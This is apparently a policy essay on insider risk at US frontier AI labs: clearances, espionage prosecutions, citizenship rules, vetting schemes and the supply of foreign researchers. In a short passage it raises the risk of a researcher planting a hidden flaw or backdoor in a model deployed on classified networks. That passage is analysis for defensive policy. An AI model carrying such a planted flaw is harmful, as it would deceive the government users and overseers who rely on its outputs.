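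An AI lab has a similar imbalance, because most of the people who understand its models best are uncleared. If a model fails on a classified network, a cleared support engineer may have to follow instructions from a researcher who cannot see the screen. The engineers the labs advertise for have much stronger technical backgrounds than many of Microsoft's escorts did, so they are more likely to catch a harmful command. But no engineer can inspect a model's billions of parameters for a hidden flaw, and every new release comes from uncleared staff.

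An air gap limits the damage from a malicious update, which could still corrupt answers or break the system but could not send secrets back over the internet. In this respect, a lab's isolated model is safer than the cloud that Microsoft's escorts looked after. But the isolated model takes longer to repair, which pressures staff to find shortcuts.

### Pay, promotion and influence

The advertisements show no clear pay premium for cleared work. The best comparison is within SpaceX, where special programs engineers, who must obtain a Top Secret clearance, have a base salary range of $150,000 to $350,000. Engineers who work on Grok's training software or its chat product need no clearance and have a range of $180,000 to $440,000. The special programs job asks for less experience than some of the others, which may account for part of the gap.

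At Anthropic, the public-sector engineer, who needs only citizenship, can earn $320,000 to $485,000, while the solutions architect with the TS/SCI clearance can earn $270,000 to $345,000. These are different occupations, so the comparison does not show that a clearance lowers pay. Three OpenAI government job advertisements all list a TS/SCI clearance or its equivalent, but their salaries vary just as widely: $126,000 to $175,000 for the clearance administrator, $145,800 to $280,000 for the deployment engineer, and $266,000 to $370,000 for the delivery lead. The type of work seems to affect pay more than the clearance does. These figures exclude stock, which can be worth more than the salary at these companies.

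Cleared staff can influence the wider company. OpenAI expects its deployment engineers to pass on what they learn from government customers to the teams that build its models, and its delivery lead directs projects that include researchers. The special programs security manager can stop activity that would break security rules. These responsibilities could give a small team considerable influence if government contracts became a large part of the business. However, the job advertisements only describe what the company wants from these employees and don't show how often anyone takes their advice.

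A clearance's effect on promotion is hard to assess because no lab has published promotion rates for cleared and uncleared staff, or their pay for the same job at the same level. A clearance could help an engineer who wants to lead a lab's growing government business. It could also hold her back, since a manager without the right access cannot see her classified work, and she cannot publish it or show it to the researchers who decide what the lab builds next.

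## Espionage cases and the dispute over foreign staff

Labs close off floors and hire counterintelligence staff because they expect foreign governments to reach their secrets through employees. Some officials and technology executives want labs to go further and limit what foreign staff can see. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier labs hold secrets worth stealing.
2. Foreign governments recruit or coerce employees to get such secrets.
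3. Foreign nationals are easier to recruit or coerce than citizens.
4. Labs should therefore limit foreign nationals' access.

Few people dispute that AI labs hold valuable secrets, or that governments try to obtain them through insiders. People disagree about whether citizenship is a good predictor of which insiders will cooperate, and whether restricting foreign nationals would be the best response even if it were.

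### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. According to his indictment, he began copying confidential files about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers in 2022. He pasted the text into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. According to Business Today (2026), prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents showed plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform for China's needs, and Ding also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government.

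On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict a former Google worker on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. The same statute creates both crimes, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

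Judge Vince Chhabria later set the espionage counts aside. He found too little evidence that Ding meant to help China's government at the time, or knew that he would, according to Business Today. The seven theft convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. (Miller gives the fine as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000.)

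The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced the January verdict, so it is out of date as proof of state espionage. The case does show that an engineer at an AI company could take thousands of pages of secrets and that he thought they were worth building a business on. However, the files concerned hardware and data centers, not model weights.

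The evidence for government involvement is weaker. Ding looks more like a founder who wanted a head start than an agent under orders. People who worry about China can reply that this distinction matters less than the court's ruling suggests, because a government can get technology without ordering anyone to take it if it subsidizes founders who bring it home. That is a fair point about Chinese policy, but it implies that subsidies attracted Ding, not that the government coerced him.

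American companies also provide a market for stolen secrets. Anthony Levandowski, another Google engineer, left to found a company that Uber bought. In 2020, he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret about self-driving cars before leaving Google. His sentence was 18 months, longer than Ding's, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, is at a much earlier stage. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted, and the company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had captured Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there, according to the US Department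 of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9. Investigators say he had used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a device that records continuously, listen to audio live and encrypt a memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. OpenAI, which has since fired him, said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices.

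Prosecutors have charged the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case with one offense, intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. In a filing quoted by Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they said his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They added that the investigation might lead to more serious charges.

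Senior officials spoke more confidently. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said the arrest showed why the global AI race matters to national security, and promised to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats.

The evidence of a Saudi connection concerns Alfozan's contacts and what Saudi officials did after his arrest. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that Alfozan replied he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say a Saudi military official paid for the one-way tickets Alfozan's wife and young son used to leave the country the day after his arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bond. Judge Alex Tse asked whether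 the offer would stand even if bond were set at $10 million, and said it looked like a blank check.

His lawyers say the family had booked one-way flights more than two weeks before the alleged installation, planning to spend his two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he always intended to return to the Bay Area. A job offer from a Saudi royal might also be unsurprising for an OpenAI engineer who worked part-time for a venture fund that invests in the Middle East.

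Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, then on November 24 allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. In the motion that persuaded him, the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

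The next day the government filed a motion to return him to custody. It said investigators had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Many of the discussions may contain trade secrets, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The government also quoted a May 2026 message in which the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He answered "100," slang for full agreement.

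KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on the motion was set for December 3. If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, an innocent purpose is hard to believe, but they do not show whom he made them for. He could have wanted the same meetings whether he planned to start a company or was working for the Saudi government.

### Which rules would have covered Alfozan

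Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November 2026. The table shows how the main requirements applied to him as a green-card holder, and how they would have applied a few months later if he had become a citizen.

| Requirement | As a green-card holder | As a naturalized citizen |
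|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Not eligible, but would need one only for classified work | Eligible for consideration; Saudi ties may weigh in the decision |
| Deemed-export rule | Exempt | Exempt |
| Job limited to citizens by law or contract | Excluded | Can apply |
| The lab's own vetting | Depends on the lab | Depends on the lab |

An export order like the one Anthropic received in June would not have affected him, because it covered only foreign persons. OpenAI could not have lawfully rejected him in July 2025 just for lacking citizenship, unless a law or contract required citizenship. He had held his green card for about five years, so he probably had not yet delayed a citizenship application long enough to lose the protection of hiring law.

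Only OpenAI's own checks applied to him in his ordinary work. A check on his foreign contacts might have revealed the venture fund, since he spoke publicly about his career and listed his work history online. It would have been less likely to reveal private WhatsApp messages, some of which he sent long after OpenAI hired him.

Prosecutors say he entered a room he had no reason to be in, so the alleged method also did not depend on what his job let him see. A locked door or a routine sweep for devices might have stopped him, and either would work equally well against a US-born engineer who tried the same thing.

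### Who gets caught spying

An older case from Silicon Valley is better evidence that governments recruit technology workers. US prosecutors said that Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up private information about the kingdom's critics. Ahmad Abouammo was a US citizen and Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Alzabarah had left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial.

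A citizens-only rule would have excluded Alzabarah but not Abouammo. However, the case also supports one reason to consider nationality, since punishment deters employees less when they can go home to a country that will not send them back. Prosecutors opposing bail for Alfozan pointed out that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. The same concern applies to anyone who could safely flee to such a country, including some dual citizens but not, for example, most Canadians.

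Larger counts differ on whether most spies were foreign-born. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who committed or attempted espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60 percent were foreign-born, far above the foreign-born share of the population. A 2008 study by Katherine Herbig for the Defense Department's personnel security research center found that 65 percent of the Americans who had spied since 1990 were born in the United States. The other 35 percent were naturalized, which is also well above their share of the population.

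These figures give some support to the view that foreign ties raise the risk, but they are much weaker evidence about citizenship. Nowrasteh counted by place of birth, so his foreign-born group includes naturalized citizens, whom a citizenship rule would not exclude. The related crimes he counted include illegal exports, which differ from copying an employer's files. Herbig studied only Americans, many of whom spied on the government, which rarely gives non-citizens access to secrets. Her numbers cannot show whether foreign nationals are more or less dangerous than citizens in the same job at a private company.

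Prosecutions also depend on where investigators look. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative directed prosecutors to find economic espionage linked to China, which would have raised the number of Chinese defendants even if behavior had not changed. Andrew Kim, a lawyer who studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act up to 2015, found that about a fifth of defendants with Asian names were never proven guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. Charges are therefore a poor substitute for convictions, and convictions can also change, as Ding's did.

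A lab would need to compare the rate of theft among its foreign staff with the rate among citizens who have the same access. Nobody can calculate those rates from these counts, which include the people caught but not everyone who could have stolen something. The counts also omit undetected spies, and a careful government would try to recruit people who do not attract attention. According to Just Security, China has courted leading researchers with no ties to the country. If it can recruit them openly, it could presumably approach some of them secretly.

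### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

Arguments about Chinese staff often focus on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the conduct is a crime.

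The duty applies to Chinese citizens, with no exception for those who live abroad, and the law allows the agencies to operate outside China. On a literal reading, a Chinese engineer in San Francisco would be breaking Chinese law if she refused to hand over her employer's secrets. Another article requires intelligence work to respect human rights and individuals' lawful interests, but relying on it would be risky because China has no independent court to hear her complaint.

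China does not recognize dual nationality. A Chinese citizen who settles in the United States and becomes American automatically loses her Chinese citizenship, so the duty formally no longer applies to her. It still applies to any relatives in China who have kept their Chinese citizenship.

Relatives in China give Beijing more leverage over an employee abroad than China's 2017 National Intelligence Law does. Chinese officials cannot detain an engineer in California, but they can threaten her relatives, seize her property in China or stop her when she visits. They could do all of this before the law passed, and other governments do it without such a law. A Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Oakland may therefore be harder to coerce than an American whose parents live in Shanghai. The law is good evidence that Beijing expects cooperation, but a lab cannot use it to identify which employees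 are exposed to pressure.

### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's staff

In a court declaration dated March 17, 2026, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael took the broader view of the National Intelligence Law. He said the law made Anthropic's foreign staff a risk, but he excused other labs because of their leadership.

His declaration supported the government's defense against two lawsuits that Anthropic had filed on March 9, after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that the label and President Trump's order for agencies to stop using its products violated its First Amendment rights.

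The Pentagon's main argument was about what Anthropic's managers might do, regardless of its engineers' citizenship. In a 40-page filing the same day, the Pentagon's lawyers said that Anthropic might disable its model or change how it behaved during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon was crossing one of its red lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

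The exception for other labs weakens Michael's point. If Chinese law makes a Chinese engineer dangerous, it does so at OpenAI, Google and xAI as much as at Anthropic, because the law binds the engineer regardless of who runs the lab. Good leadership could reduce the danger through tighter access controls or closer work with counterintelligence agencies, but then the Pentagon should compare the labs on those measures, and Anthropic might do well. Without such a comparison, the exception suggests that the Pentagon's real objection was to Anthropic's managers.

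Sabotage is a stronger reason for concern, since a foreign researcher who helps train a model could in theory plant a hidden flaw in the copy that runs on a classified network. Every lab that supplies the Pentagon faces this risk, and a disloyal American on the training team could plant the same kind of flaw.

Anthropic's reply in court addressed trust in general, saying that the company has no way to control its models once they are running in classified settings. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that distrusts a model can decline to buy it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder steps before blacklisting a supplier. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and that Anthropic might well add new red lines.

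The D.C. Circuit heard these arguments on May 19. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the label "a spectacular overreach by the department." Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao were more receptive to the Pentagon's worry that the model is opaque, and Katsas called the model unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Earlier split rulings by that court and one in San Francisco had left Anthropic unable to sign new defense contracts but free to keep working for agencies outside the Pentagon during the case.

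### Hiring citizens, or making citizens faster

Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, are among those who favor hiring citizens. A citizenship rule is practical because a lab can apply it without investigating anyone's family or guessing at anyone's loyalty. It also removes people whom another government can claim as its own, and it fits the clearance rules the lab must already follow for classified work.

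A lab that rejected every green-card holder on its own initiative would risk breaking the ban on citizenship discrimination, so the government would have to require the policy by law or contract. The policy would only narrowly have covered Alfozan, who was weeks from his citizenship interview when the FBI arrested him. It would also exclude many honest researchers to keep out a few spies.

In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan, who holds a senior national security post at OpenAI, argued that foreign AI workers should have an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" and described them as a "national strategic asset" (Dwoskin, Duncan et al., 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). The article also notes that President Trump gave medals to six technology leaders, five of them immigrants, in the same month as Alfozan's arrest.

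Faster citizenship would let more researchers apply for clearances and free them from worry about their visas, which a foreign recruiter could exploit. It would not make them less vulnerable to pressure through relatives abroad, such as a brother in Shanghai.

US law already lets the government waive the usual residence requirements for citizenship for up to five people a year who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence. In 2009 the military began a larger program that offered quick citizenship to immigrants with needed medical or language skills. More than 10,000 joined before the Pentagon stopped taking recruits through the program in 2016 because of concerns about vetting. The experience suggests that faster citizenship does not replace background checks and may put more strain on the people who carry them out.

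### Checks matched to access

Khawam and Schnabel would let labs keep foreign staff and vet them according to how much harm their access could do. The government already grades its own positions this way.

For people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, the scheme draws on an exemption in the ITAR, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from military technical data. The employer can instead look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their governments' agents, and business or financial ties. For the most sensitive jobs, the lab would adapt the guidelines officials use to decide on clearances, with a detailed questionnaire and repeated checks after hiring.

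Reserving thorough checks for staff with the most sensitive access keeps false alarms few enough to investigate properly. Suppose a lab employs 2,000 foreign nationals, two of whom are spies, and its check catches 90 percent of spies but also wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent people. If the lab checks everyone, it will probably catch both spies, but it will also flag about 100 innocent employees and have no easy way to tell them from the spies. If it checks only the 100 people who can move raw weights, it will flag about five innocent people. It may miss a spy elsewhere in the company, but that spy cannot simply copy the weights.

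Neither Ding nor Alfozan would have been easy to detect. Google hired Ding three years before the copying that prosecutors described, so a check at hiring could not have found the company he later founded. Repeated checks might have found it, because he was traveling to China and raising money for a business there while Google still employed him, which is the activity a review of contacts is meant to find.

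Alfozan held a mid-level job and might have gone through only the lightest check. Grading checks by access relies on employees staying within their access, so a lab that adopts it also has to enforce those limits by locking rooms and watching closely for people who turn up where they have no reason to be.

The scheme would work better if labs applied it to citizens as well. Khawam and Schnabel wrote mainly about foreign staff because export law focuses on them, but a US-born engineer who can copy the weights can do as much damage as a Chinese one, and may have a motive such as debt or anger at her manager. Checking both groups would also lower the risk of a discrimination claim.

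### What the government has offered

A private employer cannot search intelligence files, and California law may require it to show a candidate what an outside investigator found. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, offers a way around both problems. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, these partnerships can include help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and better physical security.

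The deadline fell on October 3, six days before the FBI arrested Alfozan. It is unclear how much vetting the agencies have since done for any lab. The memorandum required them to develop partnerships, so an agency could meet the deadline by sharing threat reports without vetting any employees. The NSA said in December that it was working with AI companies against foreign spies, which suggests some cooperation but does not show that it includes background checks. In the Alfozan case, OpenAI's own staff found the recorder.

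The memorandum instructs agencies and imposes no duty on the labs, which can decline the help. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also describes the partnerships as an offer to willing companies. Requiring vetting of staff who do no government work would probably need a new law, particularly if it overrode state rules on background reports.

Investigative capacity could also be a problem. DCSA already has a large backlog, and thousands of lab employees with relatives and bank accounts in several countries would add some of its slowest cases. Graded vetting would help with this too, because a lab could send the government only the names of people in its most sensitive jobs.

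Labs also have to trust the government with what it learns about their staff. An agency that vets a lab's researchers would know which of them have vulnerable relatives or uncertain visas. Anthropic already fears that the government might target its employees' visas, and a senior Pentagon official has cited its foreign staff against it in court. Anthropic would have good reason to want limits on how officials could use a list of its researchers before handing one over.

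## How many researchers the rules could exclude, and whether they leave

No frontier lab has published its researchers' citizenship, so estimates of how many people a citizenship rule would exclude are based on other information, usually where researchers were born or went to college. At a large lab, such an estimate could be wrong by hundreds of people.

### What the workforce figures measure

The most widely quoted figure, that 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated, comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, by Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal. They used AI papers published by people at US institutions from 2010 to 2021 to list the 100 researchers with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which rewards having many well-cited papers. Removing duplicates left 217 people, of whom at least 152 were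 born or educated abroad, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

This group is quite different from the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities when they published the papers, and most were late in their careers or retired by September 2022, when Abdulla and Chahal checked. They make no claim about anyone's immigration status, but they think most of the immigrants arrived before 2010, which would have given many of them time to become citizens. A frontier lab's foreign researchers are probably younger, so more of them may still be on visas.

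Counts of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, are more recent and include younger people. They group authors by the country of their first degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share with a first degree from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. Among those working at US institutions in 2022, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent had one from the United States, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*.

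The think tank Carnegie China has since studied 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40 percent of the total. It found that 57 percent had earned their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). These figures cover authors worldwide, so they do not describe the American workforce. They also underrepresent the frontier labs, which publish much less of their work than universities do.

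There is little evidence about particular labs. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference that "roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons," according to ClearanceJobs. If she meant the legal term, about half the team would be foreign persons under export law, and even more would be unable to get a clearance, because green-card holders cannot get one either. If she used the term loosely to mean non-citizens, her figure would include green-card holders, so fewer people might need an export license.

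Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). They were star recruits, so they may not be typical of Meta's researchers, and some may be US citizens.

People who want tighter security rely on equally imprecise numbers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that "a large fraction" of frontier researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. That may well be true, but figures on where researchers were born or earned their degrees cannot establish their citizenship.

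### Birthplace, education and citizenship

The table shows how four hypothetical researchers would appear in different counts. The last two columns are the ones that matter for the rules.

| Researcher | Foreign-born | Foreign first degree | Foreign national (cannot get a clearance) | Foreign person (may need an export license) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Beijing, degree from Tsinghua, now a US citizen | Yes | Yes | No | No |
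| Born in Mumbai, degree from an Indian university, green card | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Born in Nanjing, degree from Berkeley, work visa | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Born in Ohio, degree from Oxford, US citizen | No | Yes | No | No |

A count by first degree would miss the third researcher, the only one who might need a license. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* describes a real person like him, Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but the conference counts would treat him as American because he went to college at Berkeley.

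The errors partly cancel, since some foreign graduates are US citizens and some American graduates are not. Nobody knows by how much, because company-level figures are not public, as Just Security points out. The labs have not explained why they don't publish them. No general rule requires a company to disclose its staff's citizenship, and its own records may be out of date, because a green-card holder who becomes a citizen need not tell her employer. A lab might also fear that a high number would be used against it, as the Pentagon used Anthropic's foreign staff in court. Anthropic had to identify its foreign-person employees in June 2026 to cut off their access to two models, but it has not released a count.

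### A lab of 1,000 researchers

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are US-born citizens and 700 are immigrants. The 700 is based on CSET's 70 percent figure and probably overstates the immigrant share, because it treats everyone in that group as foreign-born. The number of people the rules exclude depends on how many of the 700 have become citizens or obtained green cards.

The table works through three possibilities. In the last one, half the lab are foreign persons, which matches Mulligan's estimate if she meant the legal term. The other splits are assumptions. The bottom row assumes that a third of visa holders are Chinese, roughly China's share of the foreign group in CSET's study.

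| | Long-settled staff | Mixed staff | Recently arrived staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizens | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Naturalized citizens | 350 | 175 | 70 |
| Green-card holders | 210 | 175 | 130 |
| Work-visa holders | 140 | 350 | 500 |
| **Could be considered for a clearance** | 650 | 475 | 370 |
| **Could not** | 350 | 525 | 630 |
| **Need a license if the technology is controlled for every country** | 140 | 350 | 500 |
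| **Need a license if it is controlled only for China** | 47 | 117 | 167 |

With the same 70 percent immigrant share, a lab could have 350 people excluded from clearances or 630. If only half the lab were immigrants, split in the same proportions as the mixed staff, 375 could not get a clearance and 250 might need a license.

If 100 visa holders at a lab get green cards, the lab needs up to 100 fewer licenses but has no more people who could get a clearance. If 100 green-card holders become citizens, the lab has 100 more people who could be considered for a clearance, and it needs the same number of licenses as before.

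Getting a green card and then citizenship takes years. CSET found that Chinese professionals applying for one common type of employment-based green card waited about four years, while Indians whose applications came up for review in November 2022 had waited at least 11. Citizenship usually takes another five years, which brings the totals to about nine years for Chinese applicants and at least 16 for Indians. An Indian engineer could therefore spend most of her career at a lab without becoming eligible for a clearance, though the most accomplished researchers may qualify for a faster green card category.

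Even the lab with recently arrived staff has 370 people it could put forward for clearance, plenty for a cleared team of 50. A rule that covers only classified contracts would leave the other 630 in their jobs. The government would do much more damage if it applied the same condition to ordinary research. An order like the one Anthropic received in June would stop 500 of this lab's researchers from using the restricted model, and a citizens-only rule would stop 630.

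Most visa holders do not need a license for their work today, so the license rows show how many people a new control could affect.

### Chinese scientists after the China Initiative

The best evidence on whether suspicion drives researchers away comes from universities. Many cases in the Justice Department's China Initiative (2018–2022) involved academics accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions.

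Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues published the best-known study, *Caught in the crossfire*, in 2023. They surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them.

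An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Thinking about leaving is much easier than moving a family and a laboratory. Xie and colleagues therefore also tracked the addresses scientists gave on their papers. They counted nearly 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by roughly 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

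The timing fits the idea that the Initiative pushed people out. But Chinese universities were also offering better jobs in those years, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans, so a count of departures cannot separate these causes.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. In the same survey, about 9 percent of researchers who were not Chinese felt this way. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 US scientists around the time the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties. They found that scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

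Robert Flynn and colleagues (2024) studied people earlier in their careers and found that, between 2016 and 2019, students of Chinese ethnicity became 16 percent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States than trends among other students would have predicted. Those who did start one became only 4 percent less likely to stay in the country after graduating.

None of these studies covers frontier labs, where pay is much higher and few people depend on federal grants. Under the Initiative, researchers also faced the threat of prison, which is much more frightening than losing access to a project. The same reaction at frontier labs would therefore be surprising unless staff took a restriction as a sign that harsher measures would follow.

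### Who stays and who never comes

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the group closest to the labs' own researchers. They took 100 people from the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were at US institutions in 2019, and checked where they worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

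That is close to the roughly 90 percent of Chinese PhD students who have historically stayed long-term. The sample is small, so the true rate for such researchers could plausibly be from about 79 to 92 percent. Even 79 percent would not suggest a mass departure, despite six years that included the China Initiative, visa delays and a pandemic.

A low departure rate can still do harm if the people who leave are exceptional. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang do not claim that US policy drove him out, and he might have founded Moonshot anyway.

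Their study leaves out researchers who never came to the United States, and that group seems to be growing. Carnegie China found that 69 percent of researchers with a first degree from China worked in China in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022. Among all the researchers it studied, the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent over the same period, while the share working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

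The number of Chinese-educated researchers working outside China probably rose between 2022 and 2025, so these figures don't show an exodus. In 2022, 46 percent of the researchers in the study had a Chinese first degree and 43 percent of that group worked outside China, which comes to about 20 percent of everyone in the study. The same calculation gives about 18 percent for 2025, but the conference accepted roughly twice as many papers that year. The biggest change is that China now trains many more researchers and employs most of them.

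Damien Ma, who co-wrote the study, said that pay at China's leading AI companies is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's and that tighter US visa policy has discouraged some people from coming to the United States. The study cannot show how much each factor contributes.

Younger researchers may be more willing to return to China than those in the 2019 group. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 30 percent of the AI researchers around him go back, though this is only his impression of people he knows. The article also describes Chinese companies' recruiting booths at NeurIPS and reports that Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent.

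A different researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025. He wrote that he strongly disagreed with what he called the company's "anti-China statements," and gave them as part of his reason for going. Anthropic lost a researcher but the United States did not, and no clearance or export rule was involved. (Resignations over defense work raise separate questions.)

The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers credited on the main papers of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, and found that more than half had never held a position outside China. A strong lab can therefore recruit largely from people whom no American rule could have driven out. The study also found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned home. This is weak evidence of how many people return overall, because a sample of a Chinese company's staff overrepresents those who went back.

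### Visa costs and offers from abroad

An employee on a visa may leave for reasons unrelated to security rules. President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in September 2025. *Trump's H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that companies were at first unsure whether the fee also applied to renewals and transfers. It describes Deepak, a 44-year-old technology worker who moved his family back to India in May 2026 after 15 years in the United States. He had lost one job and found another, but did not want to keep worrying that he would have only 60 days to find work if he lost that one too.

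The fee matters less to a frontier lab than to most employers. A lab that hired 50 researchers from abroad would pay $5 million, and frontier labs already pay some engineers more than $400,000 a year before stock. Universities and small companies are less able to pay, and the labs recruit from them. About 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at US universities come from abroad, according to the Economic Innovation Group. If fewer came, the labs would have fewer people to recruit several years later.

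Money also does not remove the uncertainty. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers avoid leaving the United States in case officials refuse to let them back in. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026) reports that Kai Chen, who worked on ChatGPT, moved to Canada after the government denied her a green card.

China has tried to attract foreigners with a new visa for scientists and generous grants, but with little success so far. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). An Indian or British researcher whom a US lab turns away is therefore more likely to go home or to another Western country than to China. Excluding a Chinese researcher carries a different security risk, because her most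 obvious alternative is to work for a rival.

Researchers who return to China may also find it harder to leave again, which they have to consider before joining a lab there. Since September 15, 2026, China has restricted foreign travel by people who break its export controls, The News International reported.

### Qian Xuesen

People who oppose excluding foreign researchers often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He worked on secret American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance because it suspected him of communist ties. It kept him from leaving until 1955, when it let him go to China during negotiations over American prisoners. He later led China's missile and space programs.

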